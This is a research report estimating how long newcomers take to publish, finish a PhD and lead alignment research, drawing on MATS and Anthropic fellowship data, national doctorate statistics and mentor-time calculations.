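The 2025 survey's employer figures are unusable. The results table has 94% of cohort 8's extension fellows working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. The two categories could overlap if labs' safety teams count as safety organisations, but these fellows had only just begun a MATS extension, so most of them can't have been working at a frontier lab. The accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations at 50 to 80% or more, which doesn't match the table. MATS probably miscoded the answers.

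Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 fellows and estimated that about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as safety work, and he calls his results directional.

### Anthropic's fellowship and the others

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose and aim to produce a public output such as a paper. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety.

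For an application round that closed in January 2026, Anthropic claimed a higher figure, with over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts having produced papers. The lower share might mean that results have got worse as the programme has grown, but it could equally mean that recent fellows' papers aren't out yet, or that "published" is a stricter standard than "produced". Anthropic doesn't say how long after the fellowship it counted papers, so neither figure shows how soon fellows publish.

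The 35% figure is the strongest evidence here that a fellowship can lead to a salaried safety job, because it doesn't depend on judging whether someone "works in AI safety". It probably won't carry over to other programmes, because Anthropic selects the fellows, supervises them for four months and then decides whom to hire, so its fellowship doubles as a long job trial. Other fellowships can recommend people to employers but can't offer most of the jobs themselves.

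Clay found that 72 of the 647 fellows (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% at ERA, 14.9% at Pivotal and 6.9% at MATS. Clay suspects that ERA works partly as a feeder for other fellowships. If someone goes from ERA to MATS, a lag measured from their first day at MATS leaves out the months at ERA and the wait between the two.

The table sets out the main results by when they were measured.

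| Programme and group | Length | Milestone | Time of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, cohort 9 | 12 weeks, then an optional extension | A publication in the tracker | 4 months after start | 14% of 87 |
| MATS, cohort 7, survey | 10 weeks, then about 4 months for some | Any publication | 6–9 months after start | 73% of 30 |
| MATS, cohort 8 | 10 weeks, then 6–12 months for most | A publication in the tracker | 11 months after start | 59% of 96 |
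| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 10 weeks, then about 4 months | Any output, including posts and code | About 11 months after start | About 75% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 10 weeks, then about 4 months | Job at a safety organisation | About 11 months after start | 6–17% of 18 |
| MATS, cohorts 5–7 | 10 weeks, then about 4 months for some | A publication in the tracker | 16–28 months after start | 73% of 199 |
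| MATS, first four programmes, survey | A few months | Any publication, including forum posts | About 6 months to over 2 years after the programme | 68% of 72 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Published work from the fellowship | Autumn 2026, time since start varies | Over 65% |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Full-time safety job at Anthropic | Not stated | Over 35% |

### How much of the speed comes from earlier training?

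A fellow who publishes in nine months may already have spent six years learning how to do research. If so, nine months is how long a trained researcher takes to switch subjects.

Fellows' degrees suggest that this describes many of them. In the 2024 alumni survey, 40% of respondents had a master's as their highest degree and 20% had a PhD. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% of fellows had or were studying for a PhD, 30% had or were studying for a master's, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still at college. MATS describes its ideal technical applicant as someone with research experience "generally at a postgraduate level", though it encourages others to apply. Its scoring formula for empirical applicants in summer 2026 gave half the weight to research skills, and reduced that part of the score by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentor's subject.

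The applicant pool had also become more qualified, with the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rising from 20% for cohort 6 to 28% for cohort 9. The accompanying text describes the opposite trend, towards fewer formal credentials. The share does fall to 8% for cohort 10, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers could explain the drop.

Few fellows seem to have done an earlier fellowship. Clay found that 80 of the 647 fellows (12.4%) had, including 33 of the 218 at MATS (15.1%). MATS most often shared fellows with SPAR, a mentored research programme (13 fellows), and AI Safety Camp, where teams work on a project together (9 fellows). It is therefore unlikely that fellowships look quick just because their fellows have already done another one. Fellows may still arrive with other training, since a PhD or several years of engineering wouldn't count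 as an earlier fellowship.

Experience in the exact subfield matters less. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda reports that five of his eight fellows in cohort 8 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing very well anyway, but he had selected them from many applicants. His selection process for the next round included a five-week online programme for about 32 candidates, from which he planned to take about eight. His fellows therefore get five weeks of training before the fellowship starts, and he selects the candidates who learn fastest during that training.

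### Can applications predict who will publish?

If earlier training explained most of the difference between fellows, their applications should predict who publishes. MATS tested this with a statistical model that used education, coding-test scores and background, plus reviewers' scores for the later cohorts. The model's AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.78. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above one who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

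Of the 21 fellows from cohort 8 who did only the mentored phase, 10 published and 11 didn't. The model's AUC of 0.777 means that, in about 85 of the 110 possible pairs of one fellow who published and one who didn't, it ranked the one who published higher. For cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest single predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's publication record, meaning that people who had already published were more likely to publish again.

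These AUCs are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to fit it. With so few fellows, a model can pick up coincidences that wouldn't repeat in a new cohort. The AUCs are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 21 fellows mentioned above runs from 0.56 to 0.97.

The model could also have the opposite problem of understating how much prior training matters, because it compares fellows only with other fellows, nearly all of whom had already passed a demanding selection. Similarly, height predicts who gets into a professional basketball league much better than it predicts who scores most once there. Prior training could strongly affect whether a newcomer publishes within a year and still be little help in predicting which of 21 carefully chosen fellows will.

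Mentors' ratings are harder to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings for cohort 7, 34% for cohort 8 and 26% for cohort 9. The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25% throughout, which is true only of cohort 7. Scores on the general coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Much of a fellow's progress therefore seems to depend on things an application doesn't capture, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor work together. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on every measure.

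### What would have happened without the fellowship?

In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had affected their publications. Fourteen percent said it had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

Averaging the time savings understates the effect of MATS. If one to six months means 3.5 on average and more than six means nine, the mean saving across all respondents is about 1.4 months. But that average counts the 78% as having saved no time, when most of them reported a larger effect. For them, the fellowship may have decided whether they published at all, so there is no delay to measure.

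"Possibly" could mean a wide range of probabilities, and MATS combined the two answers, so it is impossible to tell how many people chose the weaker one. If half did and meant a one-in-four chance that the paper wouldn't exist, while the other half meant three in four, MATS would be responsible for about 39% of the publications. The other 61% of people who had published, about 41% of all respondents, would have done so anyway. These inputs are invented, and the answers come from people who liked the programme enough to fill in a survey about it, so 39% may well be too high.

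MATS has also asked fellows what they would have been doing otherwise. In winter 2023–24, 24% expected that they would have done alignment research alone, and 13% that they would have done it with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. Up to 37% of the cohort would have been doing alignment research anyway. The fellowship probably saved the most time for people leaving an unrelated job, since they would otherwise have had to study in the evenings.

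Nine months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for someone who has postgraduate-level research experience and gets a place. An engineer without that experience might first spend 14 to 19 weeks working through ARENA's material and reproducing a paper, then wait four months for the fellowship to start. At the same median pace, they would publish 17 or 18 months after deciding to enter the field, or after about 14 months if they can do the studying during the wait. Both estimates assume that they are admitted on their first attempt and then progress as fast as fellows who arrived with more research experience.

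## How long does a PhD take, and when does useful work begin?

A computer science PhD in the United States takes a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme. Preparing an application and waiting to start can add ten months to almost three years. Someone who decides now to enter alignment research this way will probably have the degree in six to ten years. They can do useful work well before then. A student may publish in the first year or two, and the top programmes expect applicants to have published already.

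### Three starting points for the same degree

The best data come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people who have just received a research doctorate from an American university. Its main sponsor is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that more than 90% of graduates respond, so the survey largely avoids the response problems that affect fellowship surveys. The latest figures found are for 2024, but newer ones may already be out, since NCSES had scheduled the next release for 25 September 2026.

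The medians in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* cover the 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024.

| Clock starts at | Median years to the PhD |
|---|---|
| Start of the doctoral programme | 5.7 |
| Start of graduate school | 6.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.0 |

Time since starting graduate school runs from a person's first enrolment in any graduate programme at any university, so it includes a separate master's degree and any gap before the PhD. Of these graduates, 70% had a master's. Time since the bachelor's degree also includes any years in a job before graduate school. Time in the doctoral programme excludes most of this, but it does include a master's that the student took in the same field at the same university, or that the doctoral programme required.

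Omar, a hypothetical student, finished his bachelor's in June 2015 and worked for two years. He began a one-year master's at another university in September 2017, went back to work, started a PhD in September 2020 and finished it in June 2026. That was 11 years after his bachelor's, 8.8 years after he started graduate school and 5.8 years after he started the PhD programme. None of these three measures gives the time from deciding to enter alignment research to finishing the PhD, which would be 6.8 years if he decided in September 2019.

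Time since starting the PhD programme is the best base for estimating a newcomer's lag, since earlier degrees and jobs mostly came before the decision to work on alignment. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives this median for computer and information sciences as 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024. The median from the start of graduate school fell from 7.7 to 7.0 years between 2019 and 2024, so students seem to be spending less time in graduate school before the PhD but not finishing the PhD itself much faster.

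The time taken to finish a computing PhD varies widely. *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014), from the Computing Research Association (CRA), covers people who finished between 2004 and 2012. Fewer than 10% finished within five years of starting graduate school, a quarter took more than ten years, and a tenth took more than 14. CRA thinks the slowest probably took time off or studied part-time. The subject matters too, and CRA's *How long does a PhD take?* notes that PhDs in theoretical computer science typically take less time than those in computer systems. In mathematics and statistics, which suit some theoretical alignment work, the median is 5.3 years from the start of the programme.

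These medians are probably slightly too low, because computing programmes have been growing. Each year's graduates include fast students from recent, larger intakes and slow students from older, smaller ones, so fast students are over-represented.

I found no comparable official median for the UK or the rest of Europe. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a forum post by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country. European programmes tend to be at the short end, partly because many of their students already have a master's.

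### Many students don't finish

The Survey of Earned Doctorates covers only people who complete the degree. To find out how many don't, the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, followed whole intakes of students who started in the 1990s. CRA reports the results for 17 computing programmes at 15 universities. Ten years after starting, 41.5% of students had the degree and 51.4% had left, so about 7% were presumably still enrolled. In engineering, 63.6% had finished.

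CRA points out that these students had unusual reasons to leave, because the dot-com boom fell within their ten years. They also started about 30 years ago, and I found no recent national rate for computing. One American programme's statistics sheet, *Computer Sci and Engineering-PHD*, gives ten-year completion rates of 80%, 71% and 44% for the 2006, 2007 and 2008 intakes, an average of 65%. The programme awarded about ten doctorates a year, so a couple of students could change any of these rates a lot. When the Council published its study, Inside Higher Ed reported that attrition might be falling outside the humanities. The current attrition rate for computing may therefore be lower than 51%, but today's AI companies could be tempting students away as the dot-com companies did.

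Dropouts make a big difference to the median. Slides from the Council of Graduate Schools give the share of students in all fields who had finished by the end of each year:

| Year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 5% | 11% | 23% | 36% | 46% | 51% | 55% | 57% |

Half of the students who finished within ten years had done so after about 5.4 years, but it took about 7.8 years for half of everyone who started to finish. Among computing students, only 41.5% had the degree after ten years. A figure like 5.7 years is therefore useful for estimating how long the degree will take a newcomer who finishes, but not their chance of finishing.

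### Getting in

80,000 Hours thinks admission to a top-20 machine learning PhD probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference. Many newcomers have neither. One way to get them is to spend a year or two working on other people's research, for example as a research assistant in an academic lab. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan) describes this as a good start for someone who eventually wants to lead research. Professors usually design assistants' projects to be publishable, and they can write strong recommendation letters. The post mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research non-profit.

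Preparation before a PhD might make the PhD more productive, even if it doesn't make it shorter. Junior PhD students often begin by helping a more senior student or postdoc, and Gleave thinks that someone who arrives with experience could skip that stage.

Most American PhD deadlines fall around mid-December for programmes that start the next September, according to Bilal Chughtai's late-2024 guide, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. Someone who decides to apply in January therefore waits 11 months for the deadline and nine more to start. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work. The harder part is finding three people who can write good references, ideally researchers who have supervised the applicant. Chughtai applied after a safety research programme and about a year of technical safety work.

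Competition has become much tougher. In CRA's survey of North American departments, applications to 63 of them rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, mostly because of international demand. New computer science enrolments at those departments fell by 15% in 2025. Across the whole survey, departments reported about one offer for every eight applications (13%). The true rate is probably a little lower, because more departments reported offers than applications. A person's chance of getting at least one offer is higher, since most people apply to several places.

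Uncertain funding has made it harder to start a PhD. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% between 2024 and 2025. *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline* reports that the Association of American Universities then found a further 15% drop in PhD admissions across all subjects for autumn 2026. Universities unsure of their federal grants are reluctant to promise several years of funding. An applicant rejected in one round loses a full year, so lower odds of admission lengthen the lag.

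### From decision to degree

The timeline below has a low and a high case, both for American programmes. In the low case, a person who already has papers and referees decides to apply in mid-November 2026, a month before the deadline. In the high case, the person decides a month later, just misses the deadline, and works as a research assistant for two years before applying.

| Stage | Low case | High case |
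|---|---|---|
| Preparing to apply | 1 month | 24 months |
| Waiting from the deadline to the first day | 9 months | 9 months |
| Doctoral programme | 60 months | 84 months |
| Decision to degree | 70 months (5.8 years) | 117 months (9.8 years) |
| Date of degree | September 2032 | September 2036 |

Both shorter and longer times than in these two cases are possible. Some students finish in four years, while in the Council's data for all fields, about one in five people who finished within ten years took more than seven. A year of preparation plus a PhD of median length takes 7.4 years. Someone ready to apply for a three-year PhD in Europe could finish in just under four years, though people without a master's might have to do one first.

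### When the first paper comes

Nobody seems to have measured when computer science PhD students first publish, and the nearest evidence is old. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) describes a sample of 54 people with PhDs in information science. Only 24 of them (44%) published anything during the PhD, and a third published nothing in the ten years the sample covered, which ended in 2000.

Older norms about when researchers first publish are a poor guide to machine learning today. Even in slower fields such as chemistry and psychology, the typical first publication among people who earned doctorates has moved from after the degree to several years before it. In machine learning, a student who met 80,000 Hours' bar for a top programme had two papers before starting. Counting publications during the PhD would credit the programme with work by people who could already publish when they arrived.

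In the high case above, the purpose of the two years as an assistant is to produce papers, so the first one arrives by about month 24, nearly eight years before the degree. It counts as useful alignment work only if the lab works on something relevant, and many labs don't.

In the low case, the applicant's existing papers may be on something else. If their first PhD project is about alignment and takes eight to 12 months, they have an alignment paper 17 to 21 months after the application deadline. The median MATS fellow takes about 14 months from the deadline, so a quick PhD student is only a few months behind. This comparison favors the PhD, because many first projects fail and Gleave thinks it is fine for new students to start with projects unrelated to safety. A student who does so might publish their first alignment paper in the second or third year.

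Students can also speed this up by spending time outside their lab. Many MATS fellows are already PhD students, and Gleave recommends internships with safety teams to students whose departments have nobody working on safety.

Fellowships that pay for whole PhDs in AI safety could provide much better evidence, because funders know when each student started and can look up what they published. I found no published outcomes from any such fellowship.

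### Does a PhD teach people to choose good questions?

A PhD is a very slow route if the only goal is a first paper. Gleave argues for it as a way to become a research lead. He doesn't recommend it for most people in AI safety, and he thinks a future research contributor will learn to build and run experiments faster as an engineer on a strong team.

People learn to choose good questions by trying ideas and seeing which work, and Gleave argues that mentors make this much faster. Testing an idea could take six months, but an experienced researcher can often recognise a dead end immediately and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback on around 250 ideas in five years, compared with about ten for someone working alone.

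The 250 verdicts from conversations are less reliable than the ten from finished projects, because they are one professor's predictions of what will work, and the professor may be wrong. Gleave suggests that students learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as they can, and says they are becoming research leads when they start to disagree with their advisers for good reasons. This seems right, but it requires a department with several researchers whose judgement is worth learning to predict.

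Gleave also compares a PhD with the alternatives. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which independent researchers rarely get. Employees often work on an agenda someone else has set, so they get little practice at choosing their own. A PhD student has more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off adviser, can work on almost anything. Fellowships also offer plenty of mentoring, but for months rather than years.

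Like 80,000 Hours, he points out that most research leads have PhDs, but this could be largely a selection effect, because PhD programmes admit people who already show research ability. Chughtai makes a similar case for the PhD but notes that leading a research agenda isn't the most common outcome for people with PhDs.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that PhDs can be bad places to learn because projects last months or years, students find out long afterwards whether the work was any good, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their area. Some students are only nominally free to choose their topic, because a professor has hired them to deliver a particular grant. The essay also says that academics often don't know which problems matter inside AI companies, so they invent one and spend years on it. Gleave largely accepts this last criticism. He thinks a PhD teaches people to predict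 whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result matters for safety.

Gleave and the former student describe roughly the same weekly meeting with a supervisor, but Gleave sees it as a fast source of feedback and the former student sees it as a brief interruption in long stretches of working alone. Which description fits depends on whether the supervisor's opinion is a good substitute for a result, and that varies far more between supervisors than between PhDs and other routes. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, since the former student says that learning depends mostly on having a great mentor, and Gleave says that a job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university with nobody working on safety. Their evidence is also thin, since it comes from one person who thrived in a Berkeley PhD and one who was unhappy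 in a German one.

Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, is a more concrete problem. Academics have little of it, and they can't look inside the most advanced commercial models. The former student called this a medium-sized deal. Researchers can show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks, attempts to make models misbehave and theoretical work all need less compute, and small training runs on larger models are often affordable. Even so, the former student regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of compute.

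This affects the usefulness of a student's papers more than the quality of their training. Students can learn to tell good ideas from bad ones on small models if the lessons carry over to large ones, as they often seem to in interpretability. To study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, students may have to rely on whatever access companies sell or donate.

The former student admits that a PhD is a good way to develop research taste and a reasonable choice for people who can't get a safety job. It may also add a safety researcher to the field, because a safety organisation that loses one applicant will hire another person who cares about safety, whereas the university might have given the place to someone with no interest in safety. A commenter argues that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD place if offered one, because it is the easiest research funding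 to get without a doctorate.

### Leaving early

Chughtai argues that starting a PhD doesn't lock a person in for six years, since they can leave if it goes badly or something better comes up. Applying takes a few weeks at most and costs around $80 per university, and applicants then have nine months to consider other options and change their mind before they start. Chughtai was unsure when he applied, got several good offers, and became more convinced about doing a PhD over the following year.

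The option to leave a PhD early can shorten the time to a paid safety job. It doesn't shorten the time to a first paper, which comes early anyway, or to the degree, which a student who leaves never gets.

Suppose a PhD would take six years, and at the end of each year there is a 10% chance of an offer good enough to leave for (an invented figure). The expected time in the programme is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ = 4.7 years,

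where each term is the probability that the student is still there for that year. The option saves 1.3 years on average. At 25% a year, the expected time falls to 3.3 years, and about three-quarters of students leave without the degree.

Early job offers don't shorten the time before the PhD starts, which is 33 months in the high case. In that case, a 10% chance of an offer each year cuts the expected lag from decision to job from 8.8 years to 7.4, assuming that everyone who finishes finds a job immediately. That saving is worth having, but a PhD is still a slow route. The figure also overstates the saving, because a person who gets an offer after one year of a PhD might have got one without it.

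Students who leave early also miss some of the training. Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two improving their technical skills, often on other people's ideas, and then to switch to their own. A student who leaves after two years has learned skills that a good engineering job could have taught, but misses the practice in pursuing their own ideas that makes a PhD different. Someone who wants to lead research could get a first job sooner by leaving early but take longer to become independent.

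Quitting is harder in practice than in a calculation. Chughtai warns that it may upset the adviser and harm the safety community, presumably by making professors warier of students who care about safety. The former student decided before starting that they would reconsider after a while. When they did, they found that the work was making them unhappy and unproductive, and they left. They believe many more students should quit, and that people stay because leaving feels like failure. The Council's figures for computing fit this to some extent, since only about half of the students who left within ten years did so in the first two.

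## How long before a researcher can lead work without a supervisor?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to become independent. In the most specific published estimate, Gleave and colleagues think it typically takes around five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. If those years are spent on a PhD, preparing for it and waiting for it to start bring the total to roughly six to eight years from the decision to enter the field. Some people have run teams or founded research organisations much sooner, but they are a poor guide to how long most people need.

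### Two meanings of "independent"

In alignment research, "independent" can mean that someone is able to choose and lead research, or that they have no employer. People without an employer have no supervisor and usually live on a grant.

Someone who wins a six-month grant to work alone is an independent researcher from the first day, even if they have never finished a project. The head of a safety team at an AI company may choose the research questions for a dozen people, but wouldn't select "independent researcher" in a survey because they have a manager and a salary.

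Surveys mostly record employment status. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents described themselves as doing independent research rather than working or interning on alignment, which shows who employs them but not how well they choose research questions. Before their training began, 24% of winter 2023–24 fellows picked nearly the same label when they told MATS that they would otherwise have done alignment research alone.

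For some alumni, independent research seems to be a stopgap. One respondent to the 2024 survey called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. If jobs became scarcer, the share of "independent" researchers could rise even if no one's research skills had improved.

### What mentors think of fellows' judgement

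MATS has come closest to measuring this skill. It rated fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort from 1 to 10 on "research taste", meaning how well they could set and correct the direction of their own research. A fellow at 1 needs significant guidance. One at 5 can tell when they are stuck but may not find a direction that works. One at 8 can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and one at 10 could lead a research team.

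Halfway through the ten weeks, mentors gave an average of 7.2, a little short of independence on this scale. That average could come from a group where every fellow is at about 7 and none are independent, or from one where half are independent at 9 and the rest are at 5.4. Mentors may also have been generous, since they had chosen the fellows themselves and tended to rate their technical depth and breadth of knowledge higher than the fellows did. Most mentors had supervised their fellows for only about five weeks, and employers MATS interviewed said that even three months is often too short to tell.

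Fellows rated their own taste at the start and end of the ten-week programme, and the average rating rose by 1.35 points. At that rate, someone at 5 would reach 8 in 3 / 1.35 × 10 = 22 weeks. This is hard to believe, because early gains are probably easier than later ones, and people who have just finished a research programme are likely to feel they have improved whether or not they have.

Mentors also thought that nine of the 56 fellows they evaluated could found a new safety research organisation within a year if they wanted to, while 43 could get a first-author paper into a top conference. Founding an organisation takes fundraising and hiring as well as research skill, so some people who would make good research leads could not do it.

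### Leads, founders and mentors

The usual indirect evidence is that most research leads have PhDs, but neither 80,000 Hours nor Gleave and colleagues give a count. Even an exact count wouldn't show how likely a PhD student is to become a lead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the field has 600 people with PhDs and 400 without, and that 90 of its 100 leads have PhDs. Then only 15% of the people with PhDs are leads, though that is six times the 2.5% rate among the others.

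The figure for founders does come from a count. MATS claims that 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. This leaves out organisations that have closed and includes co-founders who don't direct research. It also has no dates, so it can't show how long anyone took to become a founder.

The careers that can be at least partly dated are individual examples, such as Marius Hobbhahn's. Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus and mentor, runs Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The first MATS programme ran in winter 2021–22, and Apollo already existed when MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024, so Apollo was founded at most about two and a half years after his fellowship. For winter 2024–25, he was one of the advisers who rated applicants for MATS mentor roles.

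Jesse Hoogland, another alumnus, now runs the research organisation Timaeus. MATS lists him among its new mentors for the cohort that started in January 2024. He must have been a fellow in one of the four earlier programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, so it took him between half a year and two years to go from fellow to mentor.

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. A few months later, the head of the interpretability team unexpectedly stepped down and Nanda took over, unsure whether he would be good at it. He was 26 at the time of the interview, with an undergraduate degree and about four years in the field, so he became a lead in less time than that. He was already training MATS applicants in winter 2022–23, probably within two years of entering the field.

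All three intervals leave out earlier training. They are good evidence that a person can lead research within a few years, but survivorship bias makes them nearly useless for estimating the median time.

### Seniority comes quickly in a small field

Some people in the field argue that newcomers overestimate how many years they need. A few people made useful contributions in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. Several highly respected alignment researchers have only a few years of research experience, and they had less mentoring than newcomers can get now.

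This is encouraging, but respect depends partly on how a researcher compares with others in the field. Nanda attributes his own rise mostly to luck and timing. He says people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely quickly, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

A rough calculation shows how quickly alignment researchers become senior relative to their colleagues. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022, and MATS put the number at about 500 in early 2024. If both figures measure the same thing and nobody left in between, 300 / 500 = 60% of researchers had been in the field for more than two years. If growth had been steady, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% had been there for more than four, so someone with four years' experience had more experience than 64% of the field. In a field growing by 3% a year, the same person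 would have more experience than only 11%.

Four years may therefore be enough to become a lead but not a very good one. Organisations in a young field have to appoint leads from the people available, who don't have 15 years' experience. Their early promotions show that people with a few years' experience can get the job, but showing that they choose questions as well as more experienced leads do would require comparing the two groups' projects.

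### Academic careers

Established sciences have clearer milestones, and they come much later. In American biomedical research, a scientist typically finishes a PhD at around 30, then spends about four or five years as a postdoc, a temporary research post under a senior scientist. The usual mark of independence is a first major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds a project that the scientist leads. People with PhDs tend to get one in their early forties, more than a decade after the degree. These figures are approximate.

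The ages at which biologists win their first major grant probably overstate how long an alignment researcher needs to become independent. Those ages include school, college and any time spent in another career. A first major grant also usually requires a faculty job, and many more postdocs want those jobs than can get them, so part of the delay is waiting for a job. Scientists may have been choosing their own questions for years before the grant. Biology experiments are also slow, whereas a small language-model experiment may take an afternoon.

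Alignment research has no such queue for senior positions, and safety organisations can let people lead without a faculty post or a major grant. However, an NIH grant is a stricter test of ability than a job title, because other scientists judge the applicant's proposal and record. The academic figures are therefore a better guide to when someone will be good at leading research than to when they will be allowed to lead it.

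### How long research judgement takes to develop

Gleave and colleagues base their five-year figure on experience of the field and don't cite a study. They recommend doing a PhD, so it's unsurprising that the figure is close to the length of one. It shouldn't count as independent evidence alongside data on how long PhDs take.

There is good reason to expect it to take years, though. A researcher can find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may need months to find out whether the idea behind it was any good. Someone could run 50 experiments in a year and still learn how only two or three ideas turned out. Skill at designing experiments should therefore develop well before skill at choosing problems. Within a year, a fellow may be able to design experiments without help but still rely on a mentor to choose problems.

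A mentor's predictions shorten the wait more in some subjects than in others. Gleave and colleagues think that working without a mentor may be only a modest handicap in mechanistic interpretability, where experiments give quick results, but a much bigger one where feedback is slow or absent. Nanda rose quickly in interpretability, so his pace may not carry over to theoretical work.

Five years also seems too precise when there is no agreed definition of leading work without a supervisor. The 8 on the MATS scale (pursuing good directions alone) and the 10 (leading a team) could easily be years apart. Gleave and colleagues mean something closer to the 10, since their research lead develops an agenda and eventually supervises junior researchers. Someone who only wants to choose and finish good projects of their own might be ready in two or three years with frequent feedback, though that is a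 guess.

### When a newcomer's work outweighs the mentor's time

A newcomer can produce useful research and still slow the field down, because supervising them takes time their mentor could have spent on research. Net output is the newcomer's work minus what the mentor would have produced in that time.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3.0. Reading drafts and checking code may add to this time, so six hours a week is a reasonable high estimate. Ninety-five percent of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have left less time for their own projects.

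How fast a newcomer improves is unknown. Suppose their weekly output, measured in hours of the mentor's own research, starts near zero and grows by g each week. If g is 1, they produce the equivalent of one mentor-hour in the first week and 12 in the twelfth, or about 30% of a mentor's 40-hour week. If the mentor spends h hours a week supervising, then after W weeks

net output = g × W(W + 1) / 2 − h × W,

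which reaches zero when W = 2h / g − 1. The table gives that week for three levels of supervision and three rates of improvement.

| Mentor's hours per week | Output grows by 1 mentor-hour a week | By 0.5 | By 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Week 3 | Week 7 | Week 15 |
| 3 | Week 5 | Week 11 | Week 23 |
| 6 | Week 11 | Week 23 | Week 47 |

The sum turns positive the following week. A fast learner who needs three hours of mentoring a week has made up for the mentor's time by week 6. A slow learner who needs six hours a week takes almost a year, so a ten-week fellowship for that learner is a large net loss of research time for the field if neither the fellow nor the project continues.

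Choosing the fellow also takes time. If the mentor spends 20 hours per accepted fellow reading applications and marking test problems, the fast learner with three hours of supervision makes up for the mentor's time in week 10 instead of week 6. A newcomer whose project fails may never make up for it, although the mentor's own project could also have failed.

Mentors' experience suggests that after ten weeks, many fellows' net contribution to research is still near zero or negative. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thinks first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. One mentor said the direct research output probably mattered less than the mentoring experience, which they thought would let them take on more people three to six months earlier. But another credited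 the programme with a benchmarking project that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

The calculation undervalues newcomers because it only counts output during the project. Someone who becomes a lead after five years of supervision may then work for decades and train others. A field that turned away everyone whose net output was negative in their first three months would later have hardly any senior researchers. But the early deficit matters more if there is little time left to make up for it.

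MATS's research managers slightly reduce the mentor's share of the supervision. The median mentor in that cohort reported gaining four productive hours over the ten weeks, or less than half an hour a week across all their fellows.

### Are mentors scarce?

People in the field often say that the shortage of senior researchers limits everything else. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, concludes that the field has strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Employers also told MATS in late 2025 that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops, and that organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision.

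MATS does not seem to be short of mentors in the simplest sense, however, because it has been turning them away. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, or 2.8 for each of the 80 places MATS expected to fill. For the summer 2025 cohort, 115 people applied to be mentors.

Fewer willing mentors were rated highly enough for MATS than the 223 requests suggest. Twelve advisers scored the mentors who applied out of 10, and MATS accepted those who scored at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. That left 38 mentors, fewer than half of the applicants. Some took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS filled only 77 places even after going back to its waiting list.

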